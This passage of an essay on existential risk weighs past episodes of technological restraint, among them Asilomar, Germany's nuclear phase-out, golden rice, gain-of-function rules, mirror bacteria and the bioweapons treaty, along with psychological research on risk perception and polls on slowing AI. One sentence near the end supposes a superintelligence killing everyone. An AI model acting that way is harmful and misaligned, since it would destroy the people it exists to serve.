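If nature is the only danger, waiting a century to settle space loses little. The tightest upper bound on natural extinction risk implies at most about a 1-in-8,700 chance of extinction per century, and the delay would lose a negligible share of the interstellar future Bostrom imagined. The loss is greater if the main threat is a human-made disaster that a settlement would survive. With a 2% local risk, going without an independent second world for a century adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Refuges could offset part of that increase, and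 a settlement begun today would be unfinished for much of the century anyway.

Gottlieb's best argument for starting early is that a settlement would take decades to build, so people cannot wait until they see the disaster coming. He compares starting early to buying health insurance before you fall ill. Political support can also disappear, as it did when the United States cancelled the later Apollo missions. These are reasons to develop the necessary skills now, but they don't require sending thousands of settlers before anyone knows whether children can grow up healthy on Mars.

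Waiting forever would be a different decision, because the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Gabriel Harry (2026) proposes staying anyway, with a giant sunshade to block the dying Sun and fusion reactors on Jupiter and the other giant planets to replace its light. He calculates that the reactors' fuel would last 9.1 quadrillion years. But if the sunshade failed, life on Earth would die within hours unless a spare were ready. The plan also needs the kind of enormous structures that Deudney wants to avoid, though not for a very long time.

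Many useful steps are reversible. Researchers can study animals in rotating space stations, test sealed habitats on Earth and send robots to try out mining and manufacturing. Even a small outpost can be temporary if its crew has a way home. Turyshev recommends adding residents only as fast as an outpost proves it can keep them healthy and recover from breakdowns.

Other steps may be permanent. Microbes from Earth could contaminate Mars before scientists learn whether it has life of its own. Children who grew up in low gravity might never be able to live on Earth. Self-replicating machines could spread beyond anyone's control. An interstellar mission would be hard to recall, although Stone notes that faster ships launched later might overtake it.

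A space settlement's independence would be hard to reverse. Governments can withdraw people from an outpost that depends on Earth, but such an outpost offers little protection against extinction. A settlement that could survive without Earth would offer real protection, but governments on Earth could no longer control it by withholding supplies. They would need to agree with the settlers on weapons, asteroid deflection and residents' rights before the settlement became self-sufficient, while each side still had something the other needed.

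## What past restraint achieved and cost

Scientists and governments have restrained several technologies on Earth, though nobody has yet had to hold a self-sufficient space settlement to an agreement. Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 and lost little by it. Germany and Japan shut down nuclear reactors, and economists estimate that people died as a result. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

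### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack urged Berg to stop because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz and Berg gave up the experiment, but by 1973 other researchers had made the technique simple enough for many laboratories to try.

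In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

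The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of risk with matching precautions. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind airlocks, showered on leaving and used bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, and batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They expected to change the rules as they learned more.

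The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976. These bound only researchers with NIH funding at first, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. According to Johnson (1982), *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, the NIH relaxed the rules in January 1980 for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and exempted research with that strain in July 1981. But in 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Within six years, the NIH had learned enough from experience to lift most of the restrictions, but it kept the system for reviewing dangerous work.

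Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists everywhere observed the 1974 pause. Both helped to bring it about, so they are not neutral witnesses. The breach that Yi describes came later and was of the guidelines rather than the pause. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. His team kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the mistake before destroying them. Genentech legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, because the guidelines were aimed at natural genes from animals and viruses.

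The feared microbes never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. If we apply the one-in-ten test used earlier for natural extinction to 100 million safe experiments, the highest believable risk is

ln(10) / 100,000,000 ≈ 1 in 43 million per experiment.

This average includes much harmless work, so it is weaker evidence about the experiments that the rules prohibited. Still, the scientists who thought the danger was imaginary were probably right about most of the research, and the pause probably did not prevent a disaster.

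Restraint in recombinant DNA research brought political benefits. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but Congress passed none. The director of the NIH preferred guidelines partly because officials could revise them more easily than laws. Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work. The drawbacks were modest by comparison. Useful products took longer than scientists had predicted, but Berg and Singer blame unexpected technical difficulties. Mertz lost the chance to be the first to clone a gene, and Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's rival method during the pause.

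### Nuclear power in Germany

The German government agreed around 2000 to close all the country's nuclear reactors by 2022, but a later government extended the deadline into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans joined protests and the government restored the 2022 deadline. It closed eight of the 17 reactors in 2011. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

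*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the cost of the closures up to 2017. A machine-learning model trained on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, prices and power plants predicted how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) puts at 1,100 a year. These figures imply that the study valued each death at roughly $7.6 million.

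In the journal version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deaths from pollution still account for most of it, but the figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier, higher estimate. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

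As a rough calculation, suppose a serious accident would cost €500 billion. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would pay for themselves only if the closed reactors had a 0.6% to 1.6% chance of such an accident each year, or roughly one every 60 to 170 years. A much higher estimate of the accident's cost would lower the risk needed to justify the closures.

The estimate also depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. Its renewable electricity capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, while output from coal plants hardly changed. Most of the estimated deaths therefore come from coal that would not have been burned if the reactors had stayed open. If the phase-out encouraged investment in wind and solar power, Germany might have built less of both had it kept its reactors, and the true death toll would be lower. Germany could also have closed its coal plants before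 its reactors. Hourly records for individual plants began only in 2015, so the model infers how those plants operated in earlier years.

Germany kept to the nuclear phase-out anyway, and in a 2015 survey more than 81% of residents supported it. Residents could see the reactors close, but nobody could identify the people who died from the extra pollution.

### Nuclear power in Japan

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, and none returned to lasting service until 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price rise as a natural experiment. They found that as prices rose, people used less energy and more died in very cold weather.

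In a summary of the study, Neidell and colleagues put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If the whole country responded to prices as the places they studied did, expensive electricity would cause more deaths than that within four years, which implies more than about 340 a year.

The comparison does not measure the benefit of the shutdown, which lay in preventing another accident. The number of deaths at Fukushima is only part of what we need to estimate that benefit. The abstract of the revised paper omits the comparison, and the study's main finding, that higher prices led to deaths in cold weather, does not depend on it.

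A government could also prevent many of these deaths without restarting a reactor, for example by paying poor households' heating bills, but somebody would still have to pay for the fuel. The evacuation was also a precaution, and it killed about nine times as many people as the radiation is expected to kill, though some evacuees would have received higher doses if they had stayed.

### Golden rice

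Critics of genetically modified crops feared that altered genes would spread in the wild or that the crops would harm people who ate them. Golden rice became the best-known case because its purpose was medical. Scientists engineered it to contain a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because it delayed introducing Golden Rice. The paper also uses the theory of option value, which weighs acting now against waiting to learn more, to infer what Indian officials must have believed about the rice. Waiting a decade was reasonable only if they expected it to do at least $199 million of harm a year.

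The $199 million measures how strongly officials acted against the rice. It is inferred from the delay itself and nobody paid it, but Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice opposition cost $2b and 1.4m ‘life years’ over 10 years* multiplies it by ten and presents the result as money lost. Divided by the 140,000 years of life the rice would have saved each year, the $199 million implies that officials acted as if the rice would do at least $1,400 worth of harm for each year of life it saved.

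The anthropologist Glenn Stone disputes that activists were to blame for holding back golden rice. In the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016), he points out that the developers had not submitted the rice to the Philippine regulator for approval. Protesters destroyed a test plot in 2013, but it was one small plot among many.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to their critics that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life. This reply blames rules rather than campaigners, and it partly answers Stone, because expensive rules can discourage developers from finishing a crop. But a variety that farmers could not yet grow would have saved nobody, whatever the regulators did. The 1.4 million years are therefore best read as an estimate of what India might have gained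 from a finished crop that people were willing to eat. Vitamin A capsules and better diets could have provided some of the same benefit.

The dispute continued after the Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Berg notes that the wider resistance to such crops is inconsistent, because some countries that keep modified plants out of their food accept medicines made with the same techniques.

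### Experiments on dangerous viruses

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve and to prepare for pandemics. Critics fear that an accident could start one. In October 2014, after several safety failures at American government laboratories, the United States stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted just over three years, until the government introduced a special review for these projects in December 2017.

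The three-year pause applied only to research funded with American public money. Private and foreign laboratories could continue, so the pause limited the danger but didn't remove it. The absence of an outbreak during those years is weak evidence that the pause helped. If the research carried a 1% yearly chance of causing an outbreak, continuing it for three years would still have left a 97% chance of no outbreak.

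The US government then issued a broader policy on gain-of-function research in 2024, and President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how this left researchers unsure which of the old categories would survive. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed its deadline for the replacement. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

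The White House approved the new rules on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), a page from the health department's preparedness agency. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026) calls them the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. They also restrict certain research abroad. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the previous rules relied on a short list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what an experiment could lead to. The new rules can therefore cover microbes that nobody had thought to list. But they are harder to apply, because a laboratory can check a list in minutes but may disagree with its funder about what an untried experiment could lead to.

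### Mirror bacteria

The 2024 warning against mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms with reversed molecules, came before anyone could build them. Those who issued it explain in Think Global Health that some of them had spent years working towards the technology. They thought it could arrive in 10 to 30 years, and that the bacteria might resist many of the immune defences of people and other living things. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the threat as existential, a description that could not plausibly apply to golden rice or a German reactor.

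This restraint should mean giving up little. The scientists judged the benefits of mirror bacteria "limited", Chemistry World reports, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. They were also open to reconsidering if compelling evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers restraint more promising here than it was with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

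A RAND report, as summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, is less optimistic. It warns that some scientists may still try to create mirror life because they doubt the danger or believe they can control it, and that a government might want a weapon. RAND also warns against relying on rules that adapt to experience. After Asilomar, scientists could start with weakened bacteria and relax the precautions as long as nothing went wrong. With mirror life, containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Researchers can safely test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but such tests may never prove that a whole organism is harmless.

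So far the restraint on mirror life rests mainly on agreement among scientists, and nobody has yet had to resist completing a mirror organism. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. In October The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules, screening of synthetic DNA orders and limits on work aimed at building the organisms.

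### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states and calls the convention a success because there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years after it took effect in 1975.

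Their account leaves out the worst violation. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

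The treaty has no system of inspection. Imperiale and Casadevall attribute this partly to the difficulty of identifying a biological weapons programme, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Large treaties are also likely to contain at least one cheat. If each of 188 members had an independent 1% chance of running a secret programme, the chance that at least one did so would be

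1 − 0.99¹⁸⁸ ≈ 85%.

Even so, the Biological Weapons Convention may have made the world safer. Most countries never built biological weapons, and those that gave them up lost little because they had other ways to defend themselves or deter attack. The United States renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty, and no country attacked it with germs afterwards. Fear of retaliation and the difficulty of controlling germs on a battlefield also discouraged their use, so we cannot credit the treaty alone. A treaty that keeps nearly all countries from using a weapon is valuable against ordinary war, but it protects much less against a pathogen that could end humanity, because a single secret laboratory might be enough.

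### When restraint holds

| Case | Breadth | Who had to comply | Ease of checking | Substitutes | Could evidence lift it? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Two types of experiment | A small community of scientists | Moderate | Other genes, weakened bacteria | Yes, by design | Yes, for seven months |
| German phase-out | All reactors | One government, a few companies | Very easy | Coal, imports, renewables | No test set | Yes |
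| Japanese shutdown | All reactors, for a time | One government, a few companies | Very easy | Imported fuels | Yes, through safety reviews | Yes, until restarts |
| Golden rice | One crop | Farmers and developers | Fairly easy | Capsules, better diets | In principle | Largely |
| Virus funding pause | Some experiments on three groups of viruses | US-funded laboratories | Fairly easy | Safer experiments | Yes, through a review | Yes, for three years |
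| Mirror bacteria | One kind of organism | Few laboratories now, more later | Hard | Mirror molecules | Yes | So far |
| Biological weapons | A whole class of weapons | Nearly all states | Very hard | Other weapons | No | Broken in secret |

Whether compliance can be checked seems to matter more than how much a restraint covers. Germany gave up an entire industry and could not have hidden a working reactor, while the Soviet Union concealed a huge weapons programme for two decades. The number of actors also matters, partly because a small group is easier to check. In 1974 the scientists able to do the forbidden experiments largely knew each other, depended on the same funders and wanted to publish their results. A secret experiment would have brought them little credit, whereas a government could still benefit from a secret weapon.

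Good substitutes make restraint easier to keep, but they can also cause most of the harm. German voters could accept the loss of nuclear power because coal plants replaced the lost electricity, but smoke from those plants caused most of the estimated deaths from the phase-out. By contrast, weakened bacteria and artificial genes let biologists continue their work with little extra danger. A government considering a ban should therefore study what people will do instead as carefully as the technology itself.

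Rule-makers relaxed restraints in response to evidence most quickly when the restraints also burdened them. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, so they had good reason to look for proof that it was safe. They also had a reason to accept that proof too soon, so critics wanted outsiders on the committee, and the government added some in 1978. Children short of vitamin A had no such influence over the rules for golden rice. Berg doubts that another Asilomar would succeed on questions such as modified crops, because economic interests and moral disagreements are now entrenched. The scientists at Asilomar reached their decision in 1975, before an organised opposition had formed.

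Seven episodes are too few to separate these causes. The restraints that were easy to check also tended to involve few actors, and the Soviet programme differed from Asilomar in almost every respect.

### Disasters that leave no record

None of these cases shows whether restraint prevented an extinction. Economists can estimate deaths from coal smoke because pollution kills people every year and governments record deaths, but they cannot count the victims of a reactor accident or virus escape that never happened. If a pause removed a 1% chance of catastrophe, 99 times out of 100 it would look pointless afterwards, because nothing would have gone wrong without it. Historians also hear less about projects that researchers quietly dropped than about public battles over rice or reactors.

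The harm done by past restraint is small compared with extinction. With eight billion people alive, a policy that caused 1,100 deaths a year would, on average, save more lives than it took if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by just one in seven million. If it raised the chance by that much instead, its expected death toll would roughly double. Fifty years of experience with treaties, reactors and laboratories cannot reveal a change that small in either direction.

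## How people and cultures judge such risks

Nobody can count the catastrophes that past restraint prevented, so people arguing over a proposed pause or ban rely heavily on their impressions of danger. Psychologists have studied these impressions since the 1970s. They found some habits of judgement that lead people towards caution, some that lead towards recklessness, and some that can lead to either, depending on who has to act.

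### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. The participants rated each on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily. The ratings formed two clusters. "Dread" covers risks that people fear instinctively and that could kill many at once. "Unknown risk" covers risks that are new, slow to appear or poorly understood.

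Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The new ranking of risks closely matched the old one, with a correlation of 0.83, and the same two dimensions explained it. On a scale that started at 10 for the safest item, nuclear power scored 64 and X-rays 20, although both involve radiation.

The 1978 finding that people wanted the largest safety improvements for the risks they rated highest did not reappear in 2013. The correlations were 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups in 1978, but only 0.19 and 0.25 in 2013, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants in 2013 rated handguns the most dangerous item but on average found the risk about acceptable, while they wanted cars to be five to eight times safer. Ratings of danger are therefore a poor guide to what people want to restrict.

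Dread also describes people's average judgments of risk better than their individual ones. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) found the two dimensions in the averaged answers of 382 people, but only modest support for them in individual answers. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg estimated that the model explains only about 20% of the variation in how risky people think things are.

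People also find it hard to judge risk and benefit separately. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated an experiment in which people who learn that a technology is riskier come to think it less useful, and vice versa. Somebody who dislikes a technology may therefore think it both dangerous and useless, and see no trade-off to weigh.

People's fear of a risk grows with the number of possible deaths only up to a point. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments in which people feared a risk that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but feared one that could kill 1,000 no more than one that could kill 100. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people respond most strongly to losses about the size of their own social circle. If so, the prospect of eight billion deaths may not frighten people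 much more than the prospect of a plane crash.

The size of a risk can still affect how people judge it. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 review, reports some evidence that people are not seriously concerned about yearly risks of one in a million, while most find a yearly risk of death of one in a thousand unacceptable. By that standard, natural extinction risk is close to negligible, but a hazard of 0.1% a year, the rate used in many of the earlier examples, is unacceptable.

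### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by inaction to equal or smaller harm caused by action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself be fatal. Any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall. Yet only 9% of the students would let the government require one that killed nine in 10,000, and 23% would accept no deaths. When the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted nine deaths.

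In a second experiment, the average student would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 children in 10,000. The limit fell to about 4.4 when students learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although no test could identify them and the overall risk was the same. Waiting has option value only if the missing information can arrive, so option value could not justify the students' extra reluctance.

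Later evidence for omission bias is stronger for blame than for choices. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.77), with weaker effects for decisions than for moral judgements. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* lists a successful 2020 replication with 313 people, which also concerned morality and blame.

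Researchers disagree about how much omission bias affects real vaccination decisions. *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* compared the bias in 103 magazine subscribers' reasoning with whether they vaccinated their children. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021), in *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, found that parents with a stronger omission bias were more reluctant to vaccinate because they expected to feel more to blame for side effects. But Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, concluded that there was no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays an important role, since few of their respondents mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

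Ritov and Baron call the preference against vaccinating a mistake because every child would be safer with the vaccine. That argument is strong when everyone knows the odds, but weaker for a new technology, where the person who acts may have misjudged them.

Omission bias doesn't always favour restraint. An engineer who does nothing leaves the machine unbuilt, but a legislature that does nothing lets the engineer continue. A minister who fears blame for a costly ban may prefer not to act on the danger.

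### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios from the first experiments on the bias, published in 1988, with two samples of just over 300 Americans. They found it in three of the four. It was strongest when participants divided a public budget for safety research. Their odds of choosing a division were at least 2.4 times as high when it was described as the current one as when it was described as a change. The bias largely disappeared when people chose the colour of a car, perhaps because changing a colour costs nothing and the result is certain.

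Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which dealt with raising human intelligence. The test has four steps:

1. Somebody says that changing a quantity in one direction would do more harm than good.
2. Ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also do more harm than good.
3. If they say yes, they believe that the present amount is about the best possible. Ask them why.
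4. If they have no good reason, suspect status quo bias.

If someone proposes halving the speed of AI development, an opponent who would welcome doubling it passes the test, because they think faster is better. An opponent who rejects both changes must explain why today's speed is about right, even though it depends on investors and chip supply and nobody chose it for safety.

The earlier example of state and transition risk makes the demand precise. At v times today's speed, the cumulative risk was

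0.10/v + 0.40v,

which is lowest when v = √(0.10/0.40) = 0.5. Today's speed would be exactly the best only if the two risks were equal. It could still be nearly the best. If experiments added 0.15 instead of 0.40, the ideal speed would be 82% of today's, but slowing down to it would lower the total only from 0.250 to 0.245.

Such a small gain might not justify the disruption of changing speed. Companies would break contracts, researchers would leave and governments would have to set up inspections. Bostrom and Ord accept that such disruption can justify keeping things as they are, and offer a second test in which keeping the old speed would also be disruptive. Suppose a chip shortage is about to halve the speed of progress, and governments keep it steady by paying for more efficient research. When the shortage ends, progress will run at twice its old speed unless they cancel the programme.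 Someone who opposes doubling the speed today, but would also oppose cancelling the programme, is probably attached to whatever is already happening.

Xiao and colleagues describe other reasons for favouring the present. People often know less about the alternatives, and a practice that has worked for years has in a sense been tested. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can also have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better.

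These are good reasons to hesitate before altering conditions that humans have survived for 200,000 years, but weak reasons to trust the present speed of AI development, which is only a few years old and still rising. Both sides can claim to defend the status quo, because people who favour restraint want to keep the world roughly as it is and their opponents want to keep it changing as it does now. We can use the reversal test to find poor defences of either position, but not to determine which speed is safest.

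### Extinction compared with near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from the second to the third was far worse than the step from the first to the second, because it would also end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. They then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. The table gives the share who chose the second step.

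| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder of long-term effects | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People die, and survivors would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

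Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The reminder supports this, since a few sentences about the future doubled the share in both countries. The sterility result is weaker evidence because its effect in the American sample could have been due to chance.

The majority answer may not be a bias. On a person-affecting view, the first step is worse because it kills 80% of existing people, while the second kills only the remaining 20%. The last version also does more than remind people of the future, since they are told to assume that survival would turn out wonderfully.

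*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports surveys of Americans and Chinese run from 2022 to 2024. Between 66% and 70% of respondents called extinction within a century bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. Among 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

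The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%, though neither difference between the countries was statistically significant. Coleman and colleagues then asked some Americans how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold they gave for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they still ranked extinction no higher against other issues. A short course in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change their priorities either. People's stated thresholds are therefore a poor guide to what they would support.

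### Which dangers a culture fears

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to and must choose which to fear. They thought people choose the dangers that justify their preferred way of life. Those who value equality worry about pollution and powerful companies, those who value free competition worry about regulation, and those who value hierarchy worry about disorder.

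The cultural theory of risk explains why groups can disagree about whether the same technology is a threat or a rescue. It is hard to test on whole societies because, after the fact, almost any fear can seem to serve some group's way of life. For individuals, Sjöberg found that measures based on the theory explained no more than 5–10% of the variation in perceived risk.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested the theory in experiments on "cultural cognition", the tendency to fit beliefs about facts to the values of one's group. In 2009 they asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which few knew much about. Values made little difference among people who received no further information. But among those who read the same balanced account of risks and benefits, people with individualist and hierarchical values became more favourable, and people with egalitarian and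 communal values became less favourable.

In a later experiment, 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England judged a study about the dangers of climate change. Those who had first read about geoengineering (altering the climate with technology) disagreed less along cultural lines than those who had first read about limits on emissions. People may thus reject evidence of a danger because they dislike the restraint that seems to follow from it. These experiments are good at predicting which Americans will disagree once a technology becomes a public issue, but they can't predict which countries will adopt it.

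The psychologist Geert Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees from around 1970 to score countries on how threatened their people feel by ambiguous situations, which he called uncertainty avoidance. The marketing researchers Sengun Yeniyurt and Janell Townsend found in 2003 that new products gained acceptance less readily in countries with high scores. The scores are nearly useless for predicting whether a country uses nuclear power. France scores 86 and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany scores 65 and has closed all of its own. Denmark scores 23 and has never built a nuclear power station. Hofstede warned that avoiding uncertainty is different from avoiding risk, because people sometimes take a known risk to end an uncertain situation.

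The psychologists Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how much they would pay for risky financial options. In their 1998 results, Chinese participants were less risk-averse than Americans, mainly because they saw less risk in the same options. The following year, Hsee and Weber reported that the difference appeared in investment decisions but not in medical or academic ones. They suggested that Chinese investors could expect more help from family and friends if they lost money.

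If they are right, the finding has little bearing on existential risk, since nobody would be left to help. Coleman and colleagues had expected the Chinese to give lower estimates of extinction than Americans, but found no such difference.

The best predictor of people's support for a technology is whether they think its benefits outweigh its risks. In *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*, a survey covering rich and poor countries, the two had a correlation of 0.94. But asking people whether the benefits outweigh the risks is so similar to asking whether they support the technology that one answer hardly explains the other.

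### Attitudes to AI and to slowing it

Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, though not China. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance, 46 for the United States and 85 for South Korea, would have suggested the opposite order for those two countries.

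Poll results on slowing AI depend heavily on the question asked. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI development. At about the same time, the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against. A later poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, a condition most people would find hard to oppose.

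Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG reported in 2025 that 70% of people across 47 countries thought AI needed regulation. Regulation has wider support than a pause, but it might mean no more than labels on AI-generated images. None of these surveys asked people to give up something they valued, such as a cheaper service or a new medicine. They suggest that many governments could restrain AI without offending most voters, but not that voters would keep supporting restraint once they had to give up such things.

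### Wildavsky's case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that trying to prevent every foreseeable harm makes a society less safe. Most harms are hard to predict, so much of the money spent on preventing particular ones is wasted. That leaves less for building the wealth, knowledge and spare capacity that help people recover from any disaster, including one nobody predicted. A society that forbids small risks also loses the chance to learn from small mistakes. He still favoured prevention where people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it.

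This argument is convincing for ordinary accidents, but it is limited when the harm is extinction, because learning from a mistake requires survivors. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that humanity cannot manage such dangers by trial and error.

The argument still applies to catastrophes that some people would survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global collapse and a 5% chance that humanity never recovers from one. The existential risk is then 0.5%, and society can halve it by halving either probability. Food stores and scattered stocks of seeds would help people recover from many kinds of disaster, including unforeseen ones. They would not help if a superintelligence killed everyone, so the only defence against that is prevention.

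Wildavsky's warning about lost learning also depends on early mistakes staying small. They stayed small with recombinant DNA, but they may not with mirror bacteria.

### Biases towards recklessness

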